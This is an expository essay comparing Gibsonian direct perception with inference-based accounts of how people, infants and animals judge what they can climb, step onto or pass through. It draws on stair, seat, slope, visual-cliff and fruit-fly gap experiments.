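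Extending the formula slightly shows how much flexibility could matter. Suppose that a stiff hip lets someone raise their thigh only to 45 degrees above the horizontal, and that the shin hangs straight down from the knee. The knee is then 0.71 × *U* above the hip instead of the full *U*. If the upper leg is 0.44 of leg length and the lower leg is 0.56, the highest step is 1 + 0.31 − 0.56 = 0.75 of leg length. With such a hip, Tom's limit would fall from 79 cm to about 68 cm, close to Ines's. Someone who could raise the thigh only to the horizontal would reach just 0.44 of their leg length. Strength also limits the height, because a person who gets a foot onto the step still has to stand up on it.

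This is a more serious problem for direct perception than for the idea that judgement follows the body. Eye height is closely related to leg length in most people, so light that specifies a step's height relative to eye height can be a good guide to whether the step suits their legs. But a young man and an old man with the same eye height and leg length get the same light from the same step. If only one of them can climb it and both judge correctly, they must be using more than that light. Followers of Gibson can say that each man has calibrated his response by climbing. Calibration must then do much more than convert eye heights to leg lengths, and it must adjust as the old man gets weaker. Their opponents will say that the old man judges the step using his knowledge that his hips are stiff.

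In 2003, other researchers looking for a single pattern that would hold at every age compared children, young adults and older adults as they climbed the highest step they could manage on two feet. They proposed an angle, calculated from the height of the step and the distance between the person's feet and its top edge just before the movement began. This angle was the same in all three groups, although the groups differed in body size and skill and moved differently. Keeping the angle constant means standing further back from a higher step, in proportion to its height. At 45 degrees, for example, a person would stand 40 cm from a 40 cm step and 60 cm from a 60 cm step.

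The researchers concluded that age affects judgements based on leg length but that people use the same variable to coordinate the climb. This plausibly explains where people place their feet. But the variable can't determine whether a step is climbable, because a child can stand at the same angle to a step that is far too high as an adult does to one that is just right. Whether the child's foot reaches the step still depends on the length and flexibility of the leg.

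A second group of researchers used a custom-built apparatus to vary the whole staircase. Three groups of participants with different leg lengths judged which stairs were climbable. The treads (where the foot lands) and risers they selected were constant proportions of their leg length, and all three groups set the limit at a pitch, or slope, of 60 degrees. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the pitch from 20 to 80 degrees, and participants judged stairs of 65 degrees or more unclimbable.

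The first of these findings is weak evidence that pitch matters. If people choose both risers and treads in proportion to their legs, the pitch will be the same for everyone, even if nobody notices it. Suppose Ines picks risers of 60 cm and treads of 35 cm. Tom's legs are a fifth longer, so he picks 72 and 42 cm, and the pitch is about 60 degrees in both cases. The second experiment is better evidence, but pitch can't be all that matters, since a staircase with risers of 1.5 m and treads of 3 m has a pitch of only 27 degrees and nobody could walk up it. Pitch is also the same for every observer, so it can help a person to perceive what a staircase affords *them* only in combination with something that differs between people.

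### How often counts as being able to

All these studies look for a height up to which a person can always climb a step and above which they never can. Franchak and Adolph argue in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions* (2014) that there is usually no such height. People's movements vary a little from one attempt to the next, so at some heights they succeed only some of the time. Franchak and Adolph propose measuring how likely a person is to succeed at each height or width and treating the resulting curve as the affordance.

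Franchak and Adolph give the example of two people who walked through doorways of different widths without turning their shoulders. The narrow-shouldered woman got through a 46.6 cm opening half the time, and the broad-shouldered man a 55.2 cm opening. The curves plotting their success against doorway width also differed in how gradually they rose. Franchak and Adolph measure this by the spread of the curve, which was 0.7 cm for her and 1.4 cm for him, meaning she was more consistent.

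The same method applies to stairs. Suppose that two people each succeed half the time on a 70 cm step, but one is steady, with a spread of 2 cm, and the other is erratic, with a spread of 5 cm. If the curves have the bell-curve form that Franchak and Adolph fitted to the doorways, their chances are:

| Height of step | Steady climber | Erratic climber |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | nearly 100% | 98% |
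| 66 cm | 98% | 79% |
| 70 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 74 cm | 2% | 21% |
| 78 cm | nearly 0% | 5% |

Researchers have disagreed about which point on such a curve to call the limit. Some have used a person's best performance, and others the point at which the person succeeds on 50, 67 or 75 per cent of attempts. The two climbers here have the same limit by the 50 per cent rule. If an experimenter let them try every step twenty times and recorded the highest step each climbed, the erratic climber's limit would probably be several centimetres higher, although the steady climber is more likely to succeed on any step below 70 cm.

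Franchak and Adolph also point out that experimenters have often tested too few heights or widths, spaced them too far apart, and allowed too few attempts at each. If someone has a 20 per cent chance of success and gets two attempts, the only possible scores are 0, 50 and 100 per cent. If an experimenter used steps whose heights differed by 7.5 cm, each would differ from the next by a tenth of Ines's leg length, as much as a ratio of 0.88 differs from one of 0.78. Such steps might show that one group has lower limits than another, but they couldn't give a precise figure for anyone.

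The curves also make it harder to say which judgements are correct. Warren's 50 per cent point was the height at which people *said* yes half the time, whereas the 50 per cent point for the doorways was the width at which people *succeeded* half the time, and the two measures can differ. When people in another experiment judged whether they could run to and catch a fly ball, their answers matched the best they could do, not what they managed half the time. Judgements also depend on the consequences of failing. People are more cautious at the edge of a drop, where they might fall, than at a narrow doorway, where they might get stuck, and they leave more room when ducking under a metal bar than under a foam one. Someone who says no to a 66 cm step may mean that they would fail, or that they don't want to risk getting hurt.

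If people perceive affordances, and an affordance is a curve relating step height to the chance of success, then a person looking at a step should perceive something like their chance of climbing it. Franchak and Adolph accept this, and cite evidence that people who point rapidly at targets for money adjust their aim to how variable their own movements are. Nanay's definition, on which a step is climbable if attempts succeed in enough of the relatively close possible worlds, fits these curves quite well, because the curve gives the proportion of attempts that succeed and the context settles what proportion is enough. Gibson's account, on which a certain pattern in the light occurs only with climbable steps, fits them less well, because at 70 cm these two people each have one chance in two of climbing the step, and there is no further fact about whether it is climbable for them.

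Franchak and Adolph make a further criticism that applies to the ratio of 0.88. An experimenter who measures only riser height divided by leg length assumes that leg length is the relevant body measurement. They recommend measuring in centimetres first, then finding out which features of the body predict success. People sway as they walk, so they need doorways wider than their shoulders, and their judgements of doorways match the width they need better than they match their shoulder width. These judgements therefore reflect how the body moves as well as its size. This favours Gibson's idea that people perceive what they can do over the idea that they compare one static length with another, although people could also have learned how much room they need by bumping into doorframes.

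### Stairs that look steeper or higher than they are

Researchers quickly applied Warren's method to other actions. *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* lists experiments on whether people can catch an object, cross a ditch or pass under a barrier. Later research on stairs has tended to address different questions instead of repeating his experiment, and some of it concerns how stairs look.

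In one of the two studies in *Does perceived steepness deter stair climbing when an alternative is available?*, researchers asked 269 people in a train station how steep a staircase was. Women, older people, heavier people and shorter people reported it as steeper than others did. Women, older people and overweight people are also more likely to avoid stairs when there is an escalator. The researchers were testing the psychologist Dennis Proffitt's proposal that people see slopes as steeper than they are and that this helps them plan climbs they can manage.

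This resembles Warren's result, except that a staircase's slope in degrees, unlike its climbability, doesn't depend on who is going up it. Ines and Tom can disagree about whether a 72 cm step is climbable and both be right, because it is climbable for only one of them, whereas if they disagree about a slope, at least one is wrong. If the stairs really look steeper to people who will find them harder to climb, perception of the slope is inaccurate in a way that may be useful. But people who dread a climb might describe the stairs as steep even if they look the same to them as to everyone else, and a survey in a station can't separate these possibilities.

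Measuring how people move their feet on stairs avoids relying on their descriptions of what they see. Skervin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Using a stair horizontal-vertical illusion to increase foot clearance* that when one riser in a flight is slightly taller than the rest, climbers tend not to notice and their feet clear the edge by less. The horizontal-vertical illusion makes vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones of the same length, and a version of it on stairs makes the risers look taller than they are. People who see it lift their feet higher.

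So a riser's apparent height affects how people move, not only what they say about it. But the pattern that produces the illusion doesn't specify a tall riser, because it also occurs on a short one. Followers of Gibson can reply that the light still specified the real height, but that climbers who glanced at the stairs didn't pick it up. They need the same reply for the taller riser that nobody notices. In Skervin and colleagues' experiment, the difference was 1 cm, or about 0.006 of the eye height of a person whose eyes are 1.6 m from the ground. A pattern can specify a property perfectly and still be useless to someone whose eyes can't detect so small a change.

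### What the same ratio can and cannot tell us

Warren's experiment could have counted against Gibson's theory. If short and tall people had judged the same height in centimetres to be the highest step they could climb, it would have been hard to argue that they perceive what a step affords each of them. But people who correctly inferred climbability from a step's height and their own leg length would also give answers that fit their legs.

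Suppose that Ines picks up climbability as Gibson thought. Her visual system responds to a ratio of visual angles that gives a step's height as a fraction of her eye height, and she has learned from experience to treat steps up to 0.44 of her eye height as climbable. Tom infers climbability instead. He estimates that the step is 72 cm high, recalls that his legs are 90 cm long, multiplies his leg length by 0.88, and judges the step climbable because 72 is less than 79. If an experimenter plots both sets of answers against riser height divided by leg length, the two curves will coincide. The experimenter could not tell from them which method each person used, and Ines and Tom might not know either.

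Warren answers that people don't need the inference, because the light already gives them the step's height relative to their eye height. This shows that people could pick up that information, but not that they rely on it when they judge steps. In 1984 he concluded more generally that perception for the control of action reflects the dynamics of the animal and its environment, which a defender of inference could also accept.

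The form of the question also favours neither side. By Turvey and his colleagues' strict definition of perceiving, someone who looks at a step and says "yes, I could climb that" seems to be judging, not perceiving. Followers of Gibson would lose much of their evidence about stairs if they excluded such answers. If they include them, they need to explain how perceiving leads to saying yes, which Turvey and his colleagues had put off.

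The ratio doesn't even show which part of the body people measure the step against. Tom is taller than Ines all over. His eyes are 180 cm from the ground, so his limit of 79 cm is 0.44 of his eye height, the same fraction as hers. Comparing short and tall people therefore can't show whether they scale the step to their legs, their eye height or their whole stature. An experimenter has to change one of these while keeping the others fixed.

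## Experiments that change the body or the view

Strapping blocks under a person's feet makes them taller without changing their thighs or back, which alters the usual proportion between eye height and what the legs can do. In 1987 the psychologist Leonard Mark fastened blocks 10 cm high to students' feet and asked them to judge the highest surface they could sit on, or the highest they could step onto. Hirose's *On (Re)tuning of the Perception of the Action Capabilities* reviews Mark's experiments and several that followed.

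Mark first checked, without blocks, whether such judgements vary with perceived eye height. Because people increasingly underestimate their own eye height as viewing distance grows, he tested five distances from 1 to 30 m. Judged eye height, highest seat and highest step all fell steadily with distance, and judged eye height correlated at about 0.95 with each of the other two. Judgements of a plain figure did not change in this way, so distance wasn't simply making everything look smaller. This ties the judgements to eye height, which could not be done by comparing short and tall people. But the participants could have been responding to the step's height as a fraction of their eye height, or calculating its height from a slightly wrong figure for their eye height.

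### Ten centimetres taller

Ines's legs are 75 cm long, and she can step up 66 cm. Mark and a colleague found that women could sit on surfaces up to about 0.9 of their leg length, so her highest seat is about 67.5 cm. With 10 cm blocks on her feet, her hips are 10 cm higher when she stands, so she can get onto a seat of about 77.5 cm. Her highest step is still 66 cm, because the block also adds 10 cm below the knee of the leg she lifts.

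If Ines still judges by the old fractions of her eye height (0.45 for seats and 0.44 for steps), she will misjudge both. If she sees heights correctly in centimetres and compares them with the old limits she remembers, she will misjudge only seats.

| | Highest seat | Highest step |
|---|---|---|
| What Ines can do on the blocks | 77.5 cm | 66 cm |
| What she accepts if she keeps her old fractions of eye height | 72 cm | 70 cm |
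| What she accepts if she keeps her old limits in centimetres | 67.5 cm | 66 cm |

Mark's participants wore 10 cm blocks on their feet. At first they underestimated the highest seat they could sit on by about 5 cm and overestimated the highest step they could climb. Walter, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity to changes in dynamic affordances for walking on land*, describe the first sitting judgements as reflecting what people could do without the blocks, but those judgements would then have been 10 cm too low rather than 5.

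The first judgements don't show whether people pick up a ratio or calculate. Suppose Ines calculates, but still uses her old eye height of 150 cm. A 72 cm seat is 0.45 of her real eye height, so she works out its height as 0.45 × 150 = 67.5 cm. That is exactly the limit she remembers, so she accepts the seat. She would make the same mistake if she picked up the ratio but her calibration was outdated.

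### Improving without practice

On each trial, the experimenter moved the surface up from 55 cm and down from 90 cm until the participant said it was at their limit. Participants' errors shrank over the trials, even though Mark gave them no feedback and let them walk about a little between trials but not sit or climb. In a further experiment with 12 trials, judgements of seats became accurate by about the ninth trial and judgements of steps by the eleventh. That experiment was small, with four students judging seats and four judging steps. Mark called this improvement *retuning*.

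*Guiding locomotion in complex, dynamic environments* describes this kind of recalibration as rapid. It is rapid compared with growing up, but van Andel, Cole and Pepping (2016), in *A Systematic Review on Perceptual-Motor Calibration to Changes in Action Capabilities*, report that it takes about 30 minutes. Other adjustments are much faster. In a driving simulator, people adjusted to altered brakes within a second of pressing the pedal.

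Hirose doesn't say whether the participants knew how high the blocks were. If they knew the height and used it correctly in a calculation, they would have been right on the first trial. If they had to guess it, they would have had no reason to guess better on the twelfth trial, unless something in between had improved the guess. Either way, they probably did not work out their new limits by adding a known length to their legs.

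That counts against deliberate calculation, but not against representation. A brain could store the length of the lower leg and revise it using signals from the feet and eyes, even if the person couldn't state the length. Someone who thinks perception uses such a record would also expect gradual improvement.

Recovery required seat judgements to go up and step judgements to go down. If Ines discovered only that her eyes were higher, she would see heights correctly in centimetres but still remember her old limits. She would then judge steps correctly but place her highest seat 10 cm too low, a larger error than before. She also has to register that the extra height is below her knees. A representational theory can explain recovery with a single correction to the recorded length of the lower leg, which changes both limits in the right way. Gibsonians need two separate adjustments, from 0.45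 to 0.48 of eye height for seats and from 0.44 to 0.41 for steps. They also need to explain what caused these adjustments, since calibration is supposed to happen through sitting and climbing, and the participants did neither.

### Swaying

Gibsonians answer that the participants were exploring. In 1990, Mark and four colleagues found that judgements of seats improved even when people did not walk around between trials, as long as they stood normally. The judgements did not improve when the experimenters restricted participants' view or made them hold an awkward posture. People sway slightly even when they try to stand still, and Walter and colleagues take these studies to show that exploratory movement such as this sway is both necessary and sufficient for retuning.

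Yang, Stoffregen and Bardy, in *Postural sway supports affordance perception*, point out that Mark's team had not measured sway. They measured it and found that people swayed less while making a judgement than at other times. Over the session, sway increased between judgements but not during them. This suggests that people were using the pauses to gather information, though they might also fidget after standing for a long time.

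Trigonometry shows how swaying could help. If Ines leans forward by one degree at the ankles, her eyes move about 2.5 cm, with or without the blocks. The floor beneath her shifts in her view by about 0.95 degrees from her normal height and about 0.89 degrees from the blocks, or 6 per cent less. So the relation between the lean she feels and the movement she sees depends on her eye height, and anyone who sways with their eyes open could use it. Mark's experiments don't show that people do. Even if Ines used it, it would give her only her eye height, so she would still need to feel where the blocks were.

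In pilot work, Stoffregen, Yang and Bardy put the blocks on people who were sitting in an ordinary chair, then asked them to stand up. According to van Andel and colleagues, who describe this work in their review of 23 studies, these people judged seats accurately at the first attempt. Standing up is much like sitting down in reverse, so it gives direct experience of how far the lengthened legs can lower the body. The reviewers conclude that people recalibrate fastest when they can try out the action they are judging.

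Gibson's followers predicted that movement would matter, while theories that treat perception as inference from a single image did not. But if the brain keeps a record of the body, it also needs a way to update it, and moving the body is the obvious one. The sway studies therefore show where the information comes from, but not whether the brain stores it as a fact about the legs.

### One record or many adjustments

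If people relied on a single record of leg length, it should serve every action that uses the legs. Hirose and Nishio tested a third action, asking twelve men wearing wooden clogs 10 cm high to judge the highest bar they could step over. The judgements showed no trend over ten trials and were on average within a centimetre of what the men could do. Hirose suggests that people may adjust differently for different actions, which would fit separate calibrations better than a single record.

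The evidence for this is weak. The men overestimated by 2.7 cm without the clogs, which may have hidden an underestimate with them on. If the clogs raised their real limit by the full 10 cm, their judgements rose by less than that. There was also little room for them to improve.

A study of reaching bears more directly on whether people calculate what they can do. Thomas and Riley asked people how high they could reach with a tool, and compared the answers with the sum of each person's perceived reach without the tool and the tool's perceived length. According to van Andel and colleagues, the direct answers accounted for judgements better than the sums did. Gibson would have expected this. Someone who believes in unconscious inference can reply that people's visual systems may not use the values people report. That is possible, but the reply makes the theory harder to test, and the result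 still counts against the simplest form of calculation.

Other results in the same review are easier to explain if people calculate what they can do. People's judgements of their reach changed after they had looked at a tool without holding it, and they could judge how high they would reach by jumping from a surface they had never stood on. Gibsonians can say that the light specifies the length of the tool and the firmness of the surface. But something still has to combine what the light specifies about the tool with what the person's arm can do.

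*Visuomotor Control of Human Adaptive Locomotion* reports that people holding a 63 cm bar walked through doorways much as they normally would, but people who had never used a wheelchair underestimated the space it needed. It says that when people adjust successfully, the nervous system represents the object as if it were an extension of the body. The results don't require that description, because practice would also improve a calibrated response that involved no such representation.

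Walter and colleagues added weight to people's bodies without changing their size. They marked a path 30 cm wide and almost 9 m long on a basketball court and asked 14 adults how far they could walk along it without stepping on the lines. The participants wore a 9 kg vest, weights of about 4.5 kg on each ankle, or no weights. Before judging, they stepped in place ten times while blindfolded, so that they could feel the weights without learning anything about the path.

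With the weights on, participants correctly judged that they could walk less far. Over eight judgements, their estimates rose by about 15 cm per trial with the vest and 12 cm with the ankle weights, towards what they could actually do. Without weights, the estimates did not change reliably. The participants had still not walked the path, and nobody had told them how accurate they were.

The ankle weights did not change eye height, so the fraction of eye height that matters for steps cannot explain this result. Light and body sway together may specify how far a person can walk along a narrow path, but nobody has described the pattern that would do so. Inference easily explains the first judgements, since people know that heavy ankles make walking harder. It explains the improvement less easily, because participants learned no new fact that they could have stated. But they might have started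 out too pessimistic and become used to the weights.

### Doorways and lowered eyes

Another approach is to change the view but not the body. Warren and Whang did this in their study of gaps by secretly raising the floor. Suppose someone's eyes are 160 cm high and they accept gaps as narrow as 0.29 of their eye height, or about 46 cm. If the floor they see is 20 cm higher than the one they stand on, their eyes are 140 cm above the visible floor, and they should now accept gaps down to about 41 cm.

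The shift in judgements showed that people scale gaps by the height of their eyes above the floor they see, rather than by comparing a stored width in centimetres with a correct estimate of the gap. But a person who calculates from an assumed eye height of 160 cm will also overestimate the gap's width by the same proportion. The experiment would have separated the two accounts better if half the participants had been told about the false floor. If knowing about it made no difference, the judgements could not have depended on everything those participants believed. Even that result would be compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's fixed routines, which beliefs cannot alter.

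Virtual reality makes it much easier to change the view, because a headset can show a room from any height while the person stands on an ordinary floor. *Perceiving distance in virtual reality* reviews experiments by Leyrer and colleagues, who asked people to look at a place in a virtual scene and then walk the same distance without seeing. People walked further when the experimenters lowered the viewpoint by 50 cm, as the geometry predicts. For someone whose eyes are normally 160 cm high, a spot 5 m away seen from 110 cm makes the same angle at the eye as a spot about 7.3 m away seen from their usual height.

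By the same geometry, raising the viewpoint by 50 cm should make the spot seem only 3.8 m away, but people did not walk less far. Lowering the viewpoint had an effect only when people felt strongly that the virtual body was their own. Both results are hard to explain by ratios in the light alone, because the light is the same whether or not people feel that the avatar is their own body. Defenders of representation can say that the avatar changes which eye height the visual system assumes, although they would not have predicted the difference between raising and lowering. Gibsonians could fairly reply that a headset is a strange place to test a theory about natural surroundings, but Gibson's followers have relied on such experiments too.

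*Simulated eye height impacts size perception differently depending on real-world posture* explains such effects by suggesting that participants may assume their eyes are as high in the virtual room as they are in reality, so a viewpoint near the ceiling makes the room look small. *The Importance of Postural Cues for Determining Eye Height* distinguishes seeing whether an object is taller than oneself from seeing its height in metres. The first requires only the level of one's eyes, while the second requires knowing how high they are. Gibsonians need not claim that people perceive height in metres.

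In *A Waist-Mounted Interface for Mobile Viewpoint-Height Transformation Affecting Spatial Perception* (2026), people moved about while seeing the world from a lowered viewpoint. Their confidence that they could get through a gap changed only near the boundary between passable and impassable. Many felt that their head was near their waist, but few felt that their whole body had shrunk in proportion. So the judged boundary can move without people believing they are smaller. They could be responding directly to the new view, or their visual system could be using an estimate of body size that they would reject if asked.

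### Hills, backpacks and escalators

Dennis Proffitt made the more radical proposal that how steep a slope looks depends on a person's capacity for effort. People may say that a 5-degree hill is 20 degrees. In *Visual–motor recalibration in geographical slant perception* (1999), Bhalla and Proffitt found that hills looked even steeper to people who were wearing a heavy backpack, tired, unfit, or elderly and in declining health.

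Proffitt's group measured perceived slant in three ways. People estimated it in degrees, matched it to a picture of a slope seen from the side, and tilted a board with an unseen hand until it felt parallel to the hill. On the first two measures, people overestimated the slant, and wearing a heavy backpack increased their estimates. The board settings were more accurate and generally did not change with the backpack. Bhalla and Proffitt concluded that people's awareness of a slope can change without a change in how they act on it, though the two are connected and can recalibrate over the long term.

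*Does perceived steepness deter stair climbing when an alternative is available?* reports a test of this idea in a shopping mall. Researchers recruited 229 pedestrians who had either just climbed the stairs or avoided them by taking the escalator. In an empty shop, each estimated the steepness of the same stairs from a life-sized image on the wall. Those who had avoided the stairs reported them as steeper, even after allowing for sex, age and weight. This was the first behavioural evidence that perceived steepness might help people choose a route.

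A Gibsonian might expect people to perceive how hard a climb would be for them and to report that difficulty when asked about the slope. Someone who thinks perception has content could say that a tired person's visual system misrepresents the angle. On the thin view of perception, the stairs look the same to everyone, and people who dislike climbing call them steep. All three accounts predict that people who took the escalator would give higher estimates of the slope. The mall study also doesn't show whether people took the escalator because the stairs looked steep or called the stairs steep because they had just avoided them.

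Durgin and colleagues (2009) objected that participants guess what an experiment is for. Someone who is handed a heavy backpack and asked how steep a hill is can easily tell what answer the psychologist hopes for. When Durgin's team gave people a cover story to explain the backpack, it no longer raised their estimates. This objection applies less to the pedestrians in the mall, because nobody gave them a backpack and they chose their route before they were recruited. Still, someone who is asked about the stairs just after taking the escalator may feel some need to justify the choice.

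Collier and Lawson's *It's Out of My Hands!* (2017) raised a related worry about the claim that objects look smaller to people who think their hands can grasp more. They suspected that earlier experimenters had mixed up two answers by asking about grasping and size on the same trial. Asking about steepness and tiredness together risks the same confusion.

The tilting board gives Proffitt's side only limited support. Other researchers argued that people set it accurately because of how the wrist moves and feels. Proffitt's defenders then built a device that did not rely on the wrist, and people were still relatively accurate with it, especially on slopes as steep as stairs. But wearing a backpack generally had no effect on how people set the board, which critics would also expect if the backpack changes only what people say.

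Firestone (2013) argued that effects of this kind would be unhelpful even if they existed, and that the theory behind them is incoherent. They might be unhelpful because a walker with a backpack can already feel its weight. If the pack also makes the hill look steeper, and she plans her pace by both how the hill looks and how heavy the pack feels, she counts the load twice. She still has to place her feet on the ground at its real angle. The same slope also matters for many different actions. A tired cyclist dreads riding up it and enjoys riding down it, and no single exaggeration of its angle would suit both.

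Proffitt separates awareness from action, so walkers can overestimate a hill's slope and still place their feet correctly. He argues that the exaggeration helps with planning, because a tired person who sees a hill as steeper will set off more slowly. But feeling tired and seeing the slope correctly would also make them set off more slowly. Gibson's theory doesn't need the exaggeration, since a tired walker can perceive that a hill will be hard work without seeing its angle wrongly.

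## Infants and animals deciding what they can climb

Adults have decades of climbing experience and many beliefs about their own legs, so when they look at a step, it is hard to separate what they see from what they know. A frog presumably has no beliefs about the width of its head, but Ishak, Adolph and Lin note in *Perceiving Affordances for Fitting Through Apertures* that frogs and toads hop through wide openings to get at mealworms and go around the obstacle when the opening is nearly as narrow as their heads.

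If a frog can do this, choosing well doesn't require concepts, and the most intellectual version of the inference theory is wrong, at least for frogs. But a frog's nervous system could keep some record of how wide its head is. Frogs keep growing after they leave the water, so whatever they use to choose has to change as they grow. The same is true of human infants, whose bodies and ways of moving change within months.

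### The visual cliff

In 1959 Richard Walk and Eleanor Gibson, a psychologist married to James Gibson, built a table of strong glass with a board across the middle. A patterned surface lay directly under the glass on one side and far below it on the other, so the second side looked like a drop, although the glass would hold a baby. According to Academy 4SC's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, they tested 36 crawling infants aged 6 to 14 months, whose parents called to them or held out a toy. Nine never left the board. The other 27 crawled onto the shallow side, and only three of them also went onto the deep side.

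Gibson and Walk also tested rats they had reared in the dark. According to Feminist Voices' *Eleanor J Gibson*, they expected these rats to wander onto both sides because they had had no chance to learn to see depth, but the rats kept to the shallow side. According to the summary line of Gibson and Walk's 1960 Scientific American article, *The "Visual Cliff"*, all the species tested by then seemed to perceive and avoid a sharp drop as soon as they could move about.

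The experiment can't show that babies are born afraid of heights, though many people took it that way. Only babies who could crawl took part, and they may already have learned something from crawling. The nine infants who stayed on the board are not evidence for or against an inborn fear.

*Early Experience and Emotional Development*, a 1992 report on four studies, found that experience of moving about affected infants' wariness of heights more than age did. Among infants of the same age, those who had been moving about longer were warier. Infants who had practised in a wheeled baby walker also became wary. One infant with an orthopaedic handicap showed no wariness while the handicap kept the infant from moving about. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes a period after infants start to crawl when they would plunge off a bed, a changing table or the top of a staircase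 if their mothers were not watching, although an inborn fear of heights would be most useful then.

Scientists at Berkeley and at Doshisha University in Kyoto tried to separate the effect of moving about from everything else that comes with crawling. Over 15 days, they trained infants who could not yet crawl to drive a motorised go-cart, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*. The US National Science Foundation, which paid for part of this research, reports that Joseph Campos, David Anderson and their colleagues trace wariness of heights to "visual proprioception", the use of peripheral vision to sense one's own movement. When a baby crawls across a floor, the floor streams past in the corners of the eyes. At a drop-off, the nearest surface is much further away and streams past more slowly, so a baby who has come to rely on the streaming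 may feel unsteady.

This explanation fits James Gibson's idea that people perceive themselves along with the world, but it explains only why drops in general should become unpleasant, not how a baby could tell a drop they can manage from one they can't.

### Crawlers who become walkers

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, thinks that infants at a drop-off are usually not afraid. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that researchers have confused avoiding a drop with fearing it, and that infants avoid impossible drops because they perceive what their own bodies and skills allow. The glass table is a poor test of this idea because it normally has one depth, every baby is safe on it, and a baby who pats the glass feels a floor they can't see.

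Infants can't answer Warren's question about which steps they could climb, so researchers have to watch what they do. Ulrich, Thelen and Niles (1990) studied which of several staircases infants and toddlers chose to climb. This is closer to Warren's question about which stairs people prefer than to his question about the highest step they can climb, since a child who picks a low staircase may also be able to climb a high one.

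Adolph finds each infant's limit and then measures how often the infant tries to go beyond it. This gives two curves, one for how often the infant succeeds, like the curves for doorways, and one for how often the infant tries. If the infant perceives their limit, the two curves should drop at about the same point.

In a study by Kretch and Adolph, experienced crawlers of about 12 months faced real drop-offs of adjustable height. According to Medical Xpress (2012), they crawled down the ones they could manage and refused those that were too high. Infants of the same age who had only just started to walk tried to walk down impossibly high ones, including a drop of 90 cm. Experienced walkers of about 18 months refused to walk over risky drop-offs but found other ways to get down. The new walkers had recently been crawlers, but what they had learned about edges while crawling did not stop them.

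Adolph found the same pattern on slopes. New crawlers go headlong down slopes that are far too steep, improve over weeks of crawling, and then make the same mistakes again when they start to walk. Infants go through a similar cycle when they learn to sit and to cruise (walk sideways while holding on to furniture). If infants were simply learning to be afraid of heights, Adolph told The World, "you shouldn't see four different learning curves" (*Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible*, 2015).

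The mild consequences of mistakes in a laboratory may partly explain why some infants step off a platform. An adult catches them, and they may not mind. Adults in Ishak and colleagues' experiments often pushed a hand into an opening that was too small for it, probably because the worst that could happen was getting briefly stuck. But mild consequences can't be the whole explanation, because crawlers in the same laboratory had the same protection and refused to go.

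The new walkers' errors are also too large to come from applying a rule learned while crawling. Suppose a crawling infant's eyes are 30 cm above the floor and the infant accepts drops of up to 10 cm, or a third of eye height. When the infant stands, eye height rises to perhaps 65 cm, and the same fraction would allow drops of about 22 cm. That would be a bad mistake, but the infant would still refuse a 90 cm drop. An infant who had stored the length of their legs as a fact should also have refused it. New walkers seem to learn which drops are safe almost from scratch.

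This fits the theory of learning that James and Eleanor Gibson shared. As *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* explains, they thought that a learner comes to make finer distinctions in the information already available. They rejected "enrichment" theories, in which a learner fills out poor stimulation with stored knowledge. On the Gibsons' view, a crawler has learned to detect what matters for crawling, and a walker has to learn to detect something else. *Infant Drowning Prevention*, which applies the same approach to babies near water, adds that infants gain control of their movements faster than they learn which surfaces will support them.

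### How far down it is, and what mother thinks

Kretch and Adolph also had infants cross bridges over drops of different depths. The Psychologist reports that the infants' decisions depended on how likely they were to fall, not how far. Kretch and Adolph asked how an infant would know that a longer fall ends in a harder landing. The infants apparently did not perceive the danger that makes adults step back from a cliff. Gibson counted falling off as an affordance of the brink, and infants may perceive this affordance without perceiving that the fall would hurt.

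One-year-olds do seem to connect depth with danger when they watch someone else. In *Dangerous Ground*, infants saw an animated ball roll into three trenches. It stayed whole in the shallow one, broke into 5 pieces in the medium one and shattered into 100 in the deep one. The infants then watched a character jump over trenches, and expected it to prefer the less dangerous jumps. Perhaps infants know about falls but don't use this knowledge when they walk, or perhaps they had learned it minutes earlier from the ball. In either case, a theory in which infants work out what to do from what they know must explain why such knowledge does so little to guide their own walking.

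Other people can influence an infant's decision. In one study on the visual cliff, twelve-month-old crawlers faced an apparent drop of 30 cm, a depth at which infants in pilot work had paused and looked to their mothers. When the mother made a happy face, 74% crossed, but none did when she made a fearful one. *Decisions at the Brink* criticises that study and tests the same idea on real, adjustable drop-offs, with mothers encouraging or discouraging experienced crawlers, new walkers and experienced walkers. The experienced infants tended to follow their mothers' advice when the drop was near their limit and it was unclear whether they could get down. New walkers followed it inconsistently.

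This result doesn't show that infants combine two pieces of evidence, because encouragement might just make them keener to go. They would go down a tiny step anyway and would not go over a cliff, so extra keenness would make a difference mainly in between. If infants did weigh a mother's "no" against the look of the drop, they would seem to need some inner state that both could bear on, which would be a problem for Gibson.

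### Fruit flies at a gap

Roland Strauss and his colleagues in Mainz, Germany, study fruit flies, which are about 2.5 mm long. They remove a fly's wings and let it walk along a track with a gap in it. If the gap looks crossable, the fly leans out and makes searching movements with its forelegs above its head, which it never does in ordinary walking. If the gap is far too wide, the fly turns back or climbs down into it. The searching movements let the researchers count decisions to cross as well as successful crossings. Flies judge the gap by eye, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Complex Motor Behaviour and Motor Learning*, and almost no fly can cross a gap wider than about 4.3 mm.

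In *Physiologie eines erlernten Körpermodells bei Drosophila melanogaster*, a doctoral thesis from Strauss's group, Krause (2015) compared small and large male flies of the same strain, whose forelegs averaged 0.93 mm and 1.07 mm long. Each fly approached each gap ten times. The table gives the median share of approaches that ended in a failed attempt, and each gap's width in foreleg lengths.

| Gap | Small flies: gap in forelegs | Small flies: failed attempts | Large flies: gap in forelegs | Large flies: failed attempts |
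|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 mm | 3.8 | 80% | 3.3 | 10% |
| 4.0 mm | 4.3 | 30% | 3.7 | 60% |
| 4.5 mm | 4.8 | 0% | 4.2 | 20% |

Large flies usually cross a 3.5 mm gap, and they still try at 4.5 mm, where small flies no longer try. When the gap is about 3.7 foreleg lengths wide, both groups often try and fail, and at about 4.2 lengths both try much less. So the two groups behave more alike when we measure the gap in foreleg lengths than in millimetres, as Warren found for people and stairs.

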